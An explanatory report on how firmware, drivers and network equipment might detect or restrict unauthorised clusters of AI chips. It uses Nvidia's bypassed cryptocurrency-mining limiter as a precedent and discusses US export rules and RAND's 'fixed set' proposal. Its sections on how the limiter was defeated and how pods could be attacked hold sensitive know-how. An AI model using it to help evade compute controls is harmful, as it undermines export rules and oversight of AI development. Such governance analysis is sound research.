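# Detecting unauthorised clusters of AI chips through firmware and drivers

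## How AI chips form a training cluster, and what firmware and drivers can see of it

Unauthorised clustering means joining AI chips into a larger computing system than a law, licence, contract or agreement allows their holder to run. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips, which need fast links to work as a single machine. A chip that could detect how many others it was working with could reveal an unauthorised training cluster, or stop working inside one. Researchers have proposed putting this check in a chip's firmware (low-level software stored on a device and run by its control processors), in its driver (software on the host computer that lets programs use the chip) or in nearby network equipment. No such check is in general use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded twenty proposed mechanisms by readiness and gave networking limits built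 into chips the lowest grade, "speculative". Limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip received a higher grade, "near-term".

An export authority, a chip seller or the parties to a treaty might declare a cluster unauthorised. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, neither exporters nor officials had a reliable way of knowing who held the chips after export. One remedy it listed was to let only a certain number of chips communicate at high speed, so that a buyer could use them but not train a leading model on them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them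 for AI training, in breach of the company's terms of service. Under a treaty, so far hypothetical, states would promise not to train new large models and would want proof that the others were complying.

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 brought a numerical definition of a large cluster into US policy. According to Ansari, it set reporting duties for cloud providers that hosted clusters with computing power above 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. A later order revoked it in January 2025. A technical check could in principle measure both computing power and link speed, but it could not determine whether a cluster is authorised, because that is a legal status. Firmware can at best produce a count or a traffic reading and compare it with a number that someone else has supplied.

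### Why training joins thousands of chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The most common kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit). A single accelerator can train a small model. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, reports a speed of about 105,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for a version of GPT-2 on one accelerator. That model has about 128 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. At that speed, three billion tokens take about eight hours. Training a model ten times larger on a trillion tokens would take the same accelerator more than three years. Memory is the tighter limit. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 gigabytes just to store them at two bytes each, and training often takes four to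 ten times as much. One accelerator holds tens or at most hundreds of gigabytes.

Developers therefore spread the work across many chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes scaling the training of Apertus, a language model, to 4,096 GPUs on the Alps supercomputer. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) presents the software that Meta wrote for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, which often need several data-centre buildings.

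The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. In each training step, an accelerator makes predictions on its share (the forward pass), then works backwards through the model to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the error (the backward pass). The results are the gradients, one number per parameter. The gradients differ between copies because each copy processed different text, so the accelerators must combine them before updating any parameters. They do this with an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from all copies and gives every copy the total. All copies then make the same update and remain identical. The amount of data to combine, M, is the number of parameters times the bytes per gradient value. For the small GPT-2 model, M is about 256 megabytes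 at each update.

The way software carries out an all-reduce matters a good deal for detection. Sending every accelerator's gradients to every other would flood the network, so a common method arranges the p accelerators in a ring, cuts the gradients into p chunks and passes the chunks from neighbour to neighbour, once round to add them up and once more to hand out the sums. Avesani and colleagues give the amount that each accelerator sends as

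2 × (p − 1)/p × M.

For the 256-megabyte gradients above, that comes to 448 megabytes per update in a ring of 8 accelerators, and just under 512 in a ring of either 1,000 or 100,000. Each accelerator also exchanges data with only two others, however long the ring. A counter of bytes sent or of direct partners would therefore give almost the same reading in a small cluster as in a very large one. The number of rounds does grow with the ring, as 2(p − 1), so the timing gives some indication of its size. But software can also use a tree-shaped pattern, which needs only about 2 log₂ p rounds and makes that indication much weaker.

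If a model is too large for one accelerator, developers have to split the model as well. Pipeline parallelism gives consecutive layers to different accelerators, each of which passes its intermediate results to the next. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside a layer and typically needs four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Operators usually keep these frequent exchanges on the fastest links, inside one server, and run the gradient exchange between copies over the slower network between servers. Training traffic comes in large, regular bursts separated by computation, though the exact pattern depends on settings. For example, the Alps engineers merged many small gradient exchanges into fewer, larger ones to use the network better.

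### Why inference needs less traffic

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, produces no gradients, so two copies of a model can serve two users without communicating. Several of the proposed checks rely on this difference from training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference in traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients fill about 1.34 terabytes, which each copy would have to send and receive at every training step. With a step every ten seconds, the traffic averages around 260 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 GPUs that answers requests at 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, with two bytes per token, needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, roughly five orders of magnitude less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their estimates imprecise, and the step time is only a plausible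 round number, but even a hundredfold error would leave a wide gap.

The gap has exceptions. When an operator first loads a model onto its chips, the parameters may have to cross the network, which briefly creates much more traffic than inference normally does. Some models also need several servers to run a single copy, and Si and colleagues tested inference spread over as many as 16. A traffic limit must then allow heavy traffic among the chips that serve one copy and restrict only what enters or leaves that group. Low-communication training also narrows the gap, because groups of chips that rarely exchange updates can use slow links.

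### The links, from chip to building

A node is one server with several accelerators in it, and the interconnect is all the links that carry data between accelerators, both within and between nodes. Within a node, the general-purpose link is PCIe, which also serves the host processor, storage and network cards. PCIe version 6 offers up to about 128 gigabytes per second in its widest common configuration. Nvidia's servers add NVLink, a dedicated connection between GPUs, and switches that let all the GPUs in the node reach one another at high speed. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, uses NVLink where it can and otherwise uses PCIe or the host's memory.

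Data travelling between nodes leave through a network card and pass through one or more switches. The network is usually either InfiniBand, designed for high-performance computing, or Ethernet with an extension called RoCE. Both let network cards move data directly between the memories of two machines with little work for the host processors. In Meta's design, one layer of switches connects the GPUs in a rack, a second connects the racks of a zone, a third connects the zones of a building, and a mesh of links joins the buildings. A message between racks takes 7 times as long to arrive as one inside a rack, a message between zones 15 times as long, and a message between buildings 30 times as long.

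The type of link does not always show whether data is moving within a node or between nodes. NVLink once connected only GPUs within a node, but NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* describes a rack, the GB200 NVL72, that joins 72 GPUs over NVLink by default. A group of GPUs joined by very fast links within a rack or a few racks is called a pod. Hu and colleagues also note that in some servers with two processor sockets, NCCL routes data between GPUs in the same machine through two network cards, to keep it off the connection between the processors. A check that treated every byte at a network card as traffic between nodes would miscount this data.

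### Firmware, drivers and the root of trust

Firmware and drivers differ in who controls them. The manufacturer writes a chip's firmware and can sign it cryptographically, so that the chip runs only signed firmware. The driver runs on the host computer, whose operating system the owner administers. Operators use management software, a layer above both, to monitor and configure many machines at once.

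Signed firmware depends on a root of trust, a protected part of the chip that holds secret keys and checks code before the chip runs it. At start-up, the chip verifies the signature on its firmware and rejects firmware that fails, a process called secure boot. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, already has a root of trust, with keys that Nvidia fuses into each chip at manufacture. CNAS notes that iPhones use a similar part to block unauthorised applications, and that some video games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

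A chip can also use the same keys for attestation, which means producing a signed statement about itself that an outsider can check. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the device generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and shares the public one in advance. It then collects measurements, such as which firmware it has loaded, and signs them with the private key. The outsider uses the public key to confirm that the statement came from that device and that nobody altered it on the way.

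A valid signature does not prove that the measurements are true, because the protected module will sign false readings if someone has corrupted them before they reach it. The most relevant readings are vulnerable to this because they come from performance counters, which track an accelerator's arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent over its links. Chipmakers added these counters for debugging, and users can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call for "secure meters", counters that the user can neither change nor clear. CNAS adds that commercial security hardware is not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the machine, such as a state or a smuggler's customer that owns the chips.

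### What each layer can observe

The data available on the accelerator itself is detailed but narrow. Ansari lists counters on the H100 for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power draw, and NVLink and PCIe bandwidth. Firmware could use these to detect that a chip is working hard and sending a lot of data, but none of them measures how many other chips share the work.

The driver mostly reports on a single host. Nvidia's command-line tool lists the GPUs that the driver has found in the machine, by serial number or another identifier, according to Arch Linux's *nvidia-smi*. On rack-scale systems, one record extends beyond the host. Nvidia's *nvmlGpuFabricInfo_v4_t* documents this record, which is available through the company's management library and gives the identifier of the NVLink cluster to which a GPU belongs and the subgroups it has joined. An inspector with the records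 from many hosts could count the GPUs with each cluster identifier. But the count would cover only chips joined by NVLink, and a training run that spans a hundred racks connects them over InfiniBand or Ethernet.

O'Gara and colleagues note that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. But they carry the traffic between nodes, and some of it can be inspected. The current version of RoCE wraps data in ordinary internet packets, which standard tools can capture. PCIe and NVLink traffic is much harder to examine without special hardware, according to Avesani and colleagues, partly because NVLink is proprietary. Each switch shows only the traffic that passes through it, but packets captured at enough switches could in principle show which machines exchange data.

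Operators' own tools show the most about a cluster. DCGM, NVIDIA's tool for monitoring and managing its data-centre GPUs, collects readings from each GPU. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*, these include the activity of the circuits that do most AI arithmetic and the transfer rates over PCIe and NVLink. Not every GPU or driver supports every reading, according to NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*. UFM, a network management tool, can list the NVLink domains it manages and query their hardware, according to NVIDIA's *NVLink REST API*.

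NCCL comes closest to counting the cluster directly. Before any data move, each GPU in a communicating group receives a number from 0 to n − 1, where n is the size of the group. Si and colleagues describe a start-up procedure in which every participant exchanges information with all the others. At 100,000 GPUs, the last one waited 100 seconds just to connect. Recent versions of NCCL also run a monitoring thread alongside each process and pass health reports between them. However, the n of a single group can be far smaller than the job, because a large job creates ten or more groups, one for each way of dividing the work. Meta's version begins with one group that contains every GPU and derives the rest from it, while the older method creates each group separately.

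All of these tools belong to the operator, which limits how far an outsider can rely on them. NCCL is open source, and Meta's engineers modified it extensively for ordinary purposes of their own. A rule that relied on NCCL to report n would work only if the operator ran a copy that still reported it accurately. O'Gara and colleagues consider management software the easiest solution for a cooperative operator, but doubt that a regulator could require it without creating easy ways round it. They also doubt that one tool could cover the mixture of suppliers and network layouts found in real data centres.

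The central difficulty for every mechanism of this kind is that the parts an outsider has most reason to trust, such as signed firmware on the chip, hold little information about the cluster, while the software that holds the most is controlled by the party it would have to watch. A designer can try to pool readings from many devices, but must then make sure that none is missing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a scheme in which the party that runs the chips (the prover) must attest to the party that checks (the verifier) that the monitoring covers every link between nodes and that nobody has tampered with the figures. The first claim is probably harder to establish, because a link outside the monitoring system produces no readings.

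The alternative is a rule that each chip can apply locally. Capping the number of direct partners would do little to limit cluster size, since a ring of any length gives each chip only two. The rule has to keep other chips out of the group, for example by fixing in advance which chips may exchange data at high speed, as the "fixed set" design does. Each chip then needs to recognise its permitted partners but does not need to know the size of the cluster.

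### Detecting, reporting and restricting

A mechanism might detect a cluster, report it or restrict it, and proposals often combine these functions. Detecting means drawing a conclusion from readings, for instance that traffic between nodes is too heavy for inference. Reporting means sending that conclusion, or the raw readings, to somebody outside. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes a reporting tool, an agent that gathers machine details and DCGM readings from enrolled computers. Restricting means slowing a link or disabling a chip, which does not require detection. For example, a permanently slow link between pods hinders every large training run, including those nobody has noticed.

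Restricting chips requires more accuracy than reporting on them. A mistaken report leads to an inquiry, in which the operator can explain that it was only loading a model, but a mistaken restriction can halt lawful work. Because training is synchronous, one blocked chip may stall thousands of others. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's scheme, the same traffic threshold can either trigger an alert or serve as a hard ceiling. Restriction has the advantage of privacy. O'Gara and colleagues observe that a chip that enforces a rule by itself need not send anyone data about its owner's work, whereas reporting creates a channel through which commercial or military secrets could leak. But if an owner defeats a restriction that sends no data, there is no outward sign of it unless a separate check reports on the mechanism itself.

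## Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter as a precedent

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a gaming card that could detect when it was being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slow the mining down. The company later named this feature Lite Hash Rate, or LHR. Like the proposed checks on clustering, it relied on firmware and a driver to enforce a rule that the card's owner might well want to break. Nvidia switched it off after about twenty months, by which time outsiders had defeated most of it.

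Ethereum miners earned money by repeating a fixed calculation, called a hash, as fast as they could, and gaming cards were good at it. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reported that professional miners bought cards by the pallet and could earn about $15 a day from the top model, while shops had few left for gamers. Nvidia wanted miners to buy a separate line of cards without display outputs. Separating the two markets also made commercial sense, because miners had hurt Nvidia's business by reselling their used cards after the previous boom.

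### What the limiter detected

Nvidia announced the limiter a week before the RTX 3060, the first card to carry it, went on sale. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) said the card's drivers would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum algorithm and cut the mining speed, or hash rate, by around 50 per cent. Nvidia gave few technical details.

Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that Ethereum mining was easy to target because it spends most of its effort fetching data from memory in almost entirely random order, unlike games and even other computing work. Smith had not seen the limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060. The limiter also affected Ethereum Classic, an offshoot with a nearly identical algorithm, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*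 (2022), but miners could still produce some other currencies at full speed.

The limiter also checked how the card was installed. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) mentions checks for a card with no monitor attached and for a card connected through one PCIe data lane instead of the sixteen a gaming computer normally provides. Cards in mining rigs are often set up this way, because many cards share one host and mining needs little data transfer.

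A limit in a driver works only if the card rejects drivers without it. Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent users from removing the limit, but did not set out the steps (quoted in PC Gamer, *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) describes signature checks on both the firmware and the driver. The handshake therefore established who had issued the driver, but not whether the driver contained the limit.

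### How it failed

That gap made the first version fail in less than a month. In March 2021 Nvidia released a developer driver without the complete limiter, and RTX 3060 cards accepted it because the signature was genuine. The company said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but copies had already spread and the driver had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of the other checks still worked. According to Wccftech's *nvidia confirms 470 05 driver enabled mining on geforce rtx 3060*, the driver unlocked only one card per machine, though large mining operations had separately defeated the limiter on machines with several.

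Nvidia then tried to stop owners from going back to older software. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May 2021 required the driver released on 29 April or a newer one. Smith's best guess was that Nvidia had burned one or more fuses, tiny permanent switches inside the chip, so that the chip would reject older firmware. The newer firmware would then reject older drivers, and the newer drivers would apply the limit. Game consoles use a similar arrangement.

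Later that month Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, with an "LHR" label on the box. Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* made clear that the limit did not apply to cards already sold. Nvidia could hardly have included them, because their owners could keep an old driver without the limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* adds that a retroactive limit would have caused a major uproar. Nvidia also exempted its flagship, the RTX 3090, which at $1,500 was less popular with miners. By early 2022 nearly all the desktop gaming cards it shipped from that generation had the limiter, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*.

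The second version lasted longer, but outsiders weakened it within three months. On 15 August 2021, an update to the mining program NBMiner restored up to 70 per cent of full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). In early 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, said it had taken about a terabyte of data and demanded that the company remove the LHR limiter, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach proprietary data leaked online*.

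The mining company NiceHash announced a full bypass for most of the limited cards on 7 May 2022 (date from The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti rose from 77 million hashes per second to about 109 million. The bypass did not work on two newer cards with a third version of the limiter. NiceHash soon had a program that gave those cards 90 per cent of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

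Ethereum abandoned mining on 15 September 2022, and by 13 October Nvidia had released a driver that no longer applied the limit. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) pointed out that the release notes did not mention the change. PC Gamer found that the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's speed from 75 million to 103 million hashes per second. In this test and the earlier one, the limited speed was a little over 70 per cent of the full speed, whereas Nvidia had advertised half for its first limited card. Mining programs may already have contained partial workarounds.

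It is hard to tell how many cards the limiter kept for gamers. Nvidia said in its financial commentary that it had limited visibility into how much mining affected demand. Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, thought the limiter had made the cards somewhat less appealing to miners, even though several programs broke it. That seems plausible, since for almost a year most of the limited cards earned miners less than they could have without the limiter.

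### Limits on using gaming cards together

Nvidia also discourages large groups of gaming cards through its licence terms, which prohibit the use of gaming-card drivers in data centres, for which it sells much more expensive chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that customers who connect gaming cards for AI training anyway may do so to save money or to avoid products under export controls, and that chipmakers could therefore gain from monitoring how buyers use their hardware. To enforce its licence terms, Nvidia has to discover a breach by other means and then decide whether to act on it.

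Nvidia's gaming cards also have technical limits. From the RTX 40 series onwards, they have no NVLink connector, and the standard drivers do not let one card read another's memory directly over PCIe. Data must go through the host's memory instead, which slows work spread over several cards but does not prevent it. This restriction works on each card without identifying the workload or counting the other cards involved, so it hinders two cards in a hobbyist's computer in the same way as two thousand in a warehouse.

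Export rules have also led to limits on individual gaming cards. The RTX 5090 D, made for the Chinese market, has a lower AI performance rating than the ordinary RTX 5090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, though Nvidia had not explained how it imposed the limit. Nvidia locked the AI throughput of a later version, the RTX 5090 D v2, in firmware, according to Jon Peddie Research's *second best not good enough says china*. Slowing each card does not by itself limit how many cards a buyer can connect.

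### From one card to many

LHR is a limited precedent for detecting clusters because each mining card works alone, so a card's own activity is enough to identify what it is doing. A cluster consists of chips working together, and even a perfect record of one chip's traffic could leave the size of the cluster unknown. In a ring all-reduce, for example, each chip exchanges data only with its neighbours, however many chips are in the ring.

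Mining was also unusually hard to disguise, because every miner had to run Ethereum's algorithm or the network would have rejected the results. An AI developer, by contrast, can change the model, the number format, the size of each training step or the way the chips communicate. Some of these changes would slow training, but none would make the result worthless.

The checks on monitors and PCIe lanes were the closest that LHR came to detecting a group of cards. They used a card's immediate surroundings as evidence that it was probably one of many, without any communication between cards. The same checks would be useless in a data centre, where chips normally have no monitors and sit on wide connections whether or not the cluster is authorised. A designer would need to find another local sign that distinguishes a permitted installation from a forbidden one.

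A limit meant to stop a government from building a powerful model for strategic reasons would also have to slow training far more than LHR slowed mining. Miners wanted profit, and an unlimited RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day in March 2021, so halving its speed was enough to remove much of the reason to buy one. Such a government might accept half speed and use twice as many chips, or train for twice as long.

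Two problems with the limiter's software control would still affect a clustering check, however well it recognised clusters. A valid signature on a driver does not help if the manufacturer signs the wrong driver, and owners will keep old versions unless the chip rejects them. A check may be easier to add to data-centre chips after sale if their firmware accepts updates. But if owners can decline or reverse the update, the check would be optional, as LHR would have been on older gaming cards.

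### The comparison with digital rights management

When Nvidia announced the limiter, Smith and Cutress called it "driver-based DRM" and doubted that it would last. Publishers use DRM, or digital rights management, to restrict how buyers use films, music or games on their own devices. Rohlf (2024) applied the comparison to AI chips in an essay about two proposals, one from the research organisation RAND and the other CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). As Rohlf describes them, a chip would run certain workloads only with a signed licence and would report its use to the licence's issuer.

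Rohlf considers a cluster-detection mechanism very similar to DRM in design and enforcement, but expects it to face stronger attackers. A state could buy many chips to practise on, extract the firmware and search it for flaws. It could also try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. Theft is a realistic concern, since Nvidia faced a ransom demand in the Lapsus$ breach over the mining limiter, which was only a feature of gaming cards. Flaws would also be difficult to fix because the attacker would have the chips. Rohlf concludes that a mechanism must be nearly perfect to have long-term value.

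It matters a great deal whether breaking one chip helps an attacker break the next. Rohlf argues that the effort an attack takes should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. If a specialist needed one working day to extract a secret unique to each chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take about 40 years of one person's time. A flaw in software that all the chips share might take a year to find, but the attacker could then unlock every chip with almost no extra work. LHR was an example of this second case, since one mining program could unlock most of the limited cards.

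Defenders of chip governance can reply that AI chips are harder to unlock in bulk than films are to copy, but this reply is strong only if the protection differs from chip to chip. Once somebody has removed the protection from a film, anyone can have a copy. A chip, as O'Gara and colleagues emphasise, is a physical object that nobody can duplicate like data or an algorithm, so an attacker would have to unlock every chip in a large cluster. If the chips share the same protection, however, the software that defeats it can spread as easily as a film.

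They can also point to stronger protections than a gaming driver. Rohlf concedes that the security hardware in iPhones has largely withstood attack in recent years, but adds that an adversary would spend far more on defeating an export control than anyone spends on unlocking a phone. Ansari describes a proposal to put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it would monitor all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. Enforcement would then no longer depend on software that the owner can replace, but the processor would be a single point of failure. On-chip mechanisms of this kind also still lack working prototypes.

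A more modest defence is that the mechanism need not work alone. The CNAS proposal is a response to the weaknesses of export controls, which must be very broad to be effective and can harm American firms. O'Gara and colleagues expect governments to keep several layers of defence, and think that confidence in the chips would have to be extremely high before anyone relaxed those controls. On this view, a check that an adversary could defeat at great expense might still be worth having. Near perfection would matter much more if governments relied on the check to allow chip sales they would otherwise have blocked.

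None of these replies addresses chips that lack the mechanism. Rohlf points out that an adversary will take the easiest route to computing power, so every sufficiently powerful chip would need the mechanism. He adds that China is investing heavily in making its own chips. Nvidia's customers had a similar alternative in 2021, when miners who wanted full speed could still buy an RTX 3090 or an older card without the limiter.

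## The 2023 US request for technical limits and RAND's fixed set

Like Nvidia's mining limiter, US export rules on AI chips at first dealt with individual chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia made versions with slower links for Chinese buyers, and in 2023 the government changed its criteria. In the same document, it asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of chips. RAND responded with the "fixed set", which allows fast links only within a predefined pod of chips.

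### Bandwidth as a test for export

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, in 2022. The agency cited China's use of advanced computing in military planning, weapons design and surveillance. The rule created category 3A090 for advanced chips and another category for computers that contain them. Exporters needed a licence to send either to China, and the agency would normally refuse one.

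A chip fell under 3A090 if it met two thresholds. The first was a computing score of 4,800, which exporters calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processed. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the second threshold as a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, in both directions across all the chip's connections except those to its working memory.

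A lower category had much weaker restrictions, aimed at countries under anti-terrorism controls. A chip fell into this category if it reached either 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*.

The 600-gigabyte threshold covered chips that had this transfer rate and chips that were "programmable to have" it, so an exporter could not have escaped the rule with a firmware or driver setting that the buyer could reverse.

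The A100's NVLink connections carried exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for China, which had the same computing speed but carried only 400 gigabytes per second over NVLink. Nvidia said that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. In 2023 the company introduced the H800, a version of the newer H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

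These cuts mainly slowed communication between chips inside a server, such as that used in tensor parallelism, and did not affect the network cards that link servers. Limiting each chip's links made large-scale training less convenient but did not prevent it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said in its next rule that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It renamed the computing score "total processing performance" and applied the strictest controls to chips scoring at least 4,800. The same controls covered chips scoring at least 1,600 if their performance density was 5.92 or more. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The agency told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate as a measure,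 but the new criteria it described contain only the score and the density. The A800 and H800 both scored above 4,800, so their slower links no longer exempted them.

Performance density was a response to clustering. Without it, the agency said, a buyer could purchase more of the smaller data-centre chips, which would together match the power of restricted ones. But the measure applies to one chip at a time and does not limit how many permitted chips a buyer can connect.

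### What the agency asked for

Near the end of the 2023 rule, the agency asked the public seven questions. In the second, it requested technical solutions that would stop 3A090 chips, or computers containing them, from working with large numbers of others to train large "dual-use" AI models with dangerous capabilities. Products with such a limit could be exempt from the controls. The first question was how a cloud provider would recognise a customer developing such a model.

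As an example of a technical limit, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a product containing a set of AI accelerators, ordinary processors and network cards, with fast links among up to 256 accelerators. Data transfer between the set and anything outside it would be capped at 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a private key held in its own tamper-proof root of trust. The agency wanted such a product to allow training "at a small or medium scale" but prevent its use for the largest models.

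The 2023 US request asked for specific designs that would be hard to circumvent, the time and cost of bringing them to market, and the likely demand for them. It also invited other hardware-based proposals. The request was therefore an early step towards a product, but it did not require anyone to build one.

The proposed ceiling was far stricter than the 2022 threshold. One gigabyte per second shared among 256 accelerators is about 4 megabytes per second each, whereas a single A800 could exchange 400 gigabytes per second with its neighbours. Limiting traffic in one direction would be enough to slow a gradient exchange, because every group in an all-reduce must both send and receive data.

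Inference would fit under the ceiling much more easily. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, scaled to 256 GPUs, comes to about 5 megabytes per second. Loading the model's 1.34 terabytes of parameters at 1 gigabyte per second would take about 22 minutes, which would inconvenience an operator who changes models often but would rarely rule out inference. Services that receive a lot of video could come closer to the ceiling.

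### The industry's reply

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue, answered the question on 17 January 2024. It offered a "cautionary note" rather than a design. It argued that foreign customers would avoid American chips with such mechanisms because they worried about privacy or feared that the US government could watch how they used the chips. The association expected the harm to suppliers to go well beyond the cost of design. It also thought it highly unlikely that anyone could track semiconductors this way, since companies ship more than a trillion a year.

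The objection about tracking is weak against the agency's example, because a pod with slow outside links need not report anything to anyone, and the exemption concerned only chips powerful enough for 3A090, a tiny part of that trillion. The privacy objection is harder to answer. A buyer cannot easily inspect a root of trust, and so has to trust the seller that a mechanism described as a speed limit does nothing else. The association also reported, in its general comments, that even foreign customers outside the reach of the rules were choosing non-American parts to avoid future trouble.

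Demand for restricted pods would depend on what else customers could buy. A company in a country with free access to Nvidia's chips has no reason to choose one. A Chinese company might be unable to buy any other American product as powerful, and might accept the limit if Chinese chips were worse. The association said China accounted for 35 per cent of US chip sales in 2022, counting all kinds of chip, so its members had a commercial interest in an exemption that customers would tolerate. It did not estimate how many customers would accept a restricted pod.

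Chipmakers might also object to the slower links. In *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like*, Shah (2024) described a separate proposal by researchers at OpenAI and several universities to limit bandwidth between clusters of chips. The industry analyst Nathan Brookwood told Shah that companies such as Intel and AMD were competing to build the fastest chips and would not welcome features that slowed them. The promise of an exemption partly answers this objection, because a pod that a company can sell in China may earn more than a faster one that it cannot. The company would still have to pay for the design before knowing whether officials would accept it.

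CNAS was still recommending a similar bargain in December 2024. It wanted the Commerce Department to define security and governance features and promise that new export restrictions would not apply to hardware that had them. The 2023 request had instead raised the possibility of relief from existing restrictions. CNAS also proposed public funding for the research, through bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would lower the risk for the first company to try.

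### How a fixed set would work

Kulp and colleagues at RAND responded to the request in January 2024 with *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Besides offline licensing, in which a chip needs a renewable licence to keep working, they proposed the fixed set, in which each chip is authorised to work in one pod. Chips in a pod communicate at full speed with each other but slowly with anything outside it. They also check whether anyone has changed the firmware or added a chip to the pod.

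Signatures like those in the agency's example could support both tests. During assembly, the manufacturer would record the public key of every device in the pod and give each device a signed list of these keys. When the pod started up, each device would send the others a fresh random number. A genuine member would sign the number together with a measurement of its own firmware and return the result. The device that sent the number would check the signature against its list and the measurement against the approved version. If both matched, it would open the link at full speed; otherwise, it would keep the link slow. The random number would stop an impostor from replaying a real member's earlier answer.

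The decision depends only on identity, so an operator cannot change it by disguising the training run. Arranging the chips in a ring does not help either, because a 257th chip's key would not be on its neighbours' lists.

Because of the same feature, the limit would restrict a lawful scientific simulation that needs 500 chips just as it would a forbidden training run. The mechanism also cannot detect what happens inside the pod, where an operator could train any model that fits.

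### Attacks on the pod

Giving each chip its own key helps protect against adding chips to the set, since an attacker would have to extract a new key for each one. But the firmware that slows the outside links would be the same in many pods, so one flaw could let attackers remove the limit in all of them, as happened with the mining limiter.

The manufacturer's signing key is the most valuable target, because an attacker who had it could approve altered firmware or a membership list of any length. An attacker might not need to steal the key, since a manufacturer can sign the wrong software by mistake, as Nvidia did when it signed a driver that disabled its own mining limiter. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by making chips refuse any list with more than 256 members, even if the list is validly signed, but the part of the chip that applies this rule would then need protection too.

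A fixed set must also cover every route out of the pod. If the mechanism controlled only the links between accelerators, the host could forward data between pods at full speed. This is presumably why the agency's example included processors and network cards. Shared storage needs similar restrictions, because two pods that can read and write the same disks can exchange data through them.

Slowing traffic is a familiar technique. Shah notes that some network devices can analyse traffic and reconfigure switches and routers through a programming language called P4. But the owner of a data centre normally controls this equipment and could remove the limit. The fixed set is meant to prevent the owner from doing so, and several companies may therefore have to build compatible protection into their parts.

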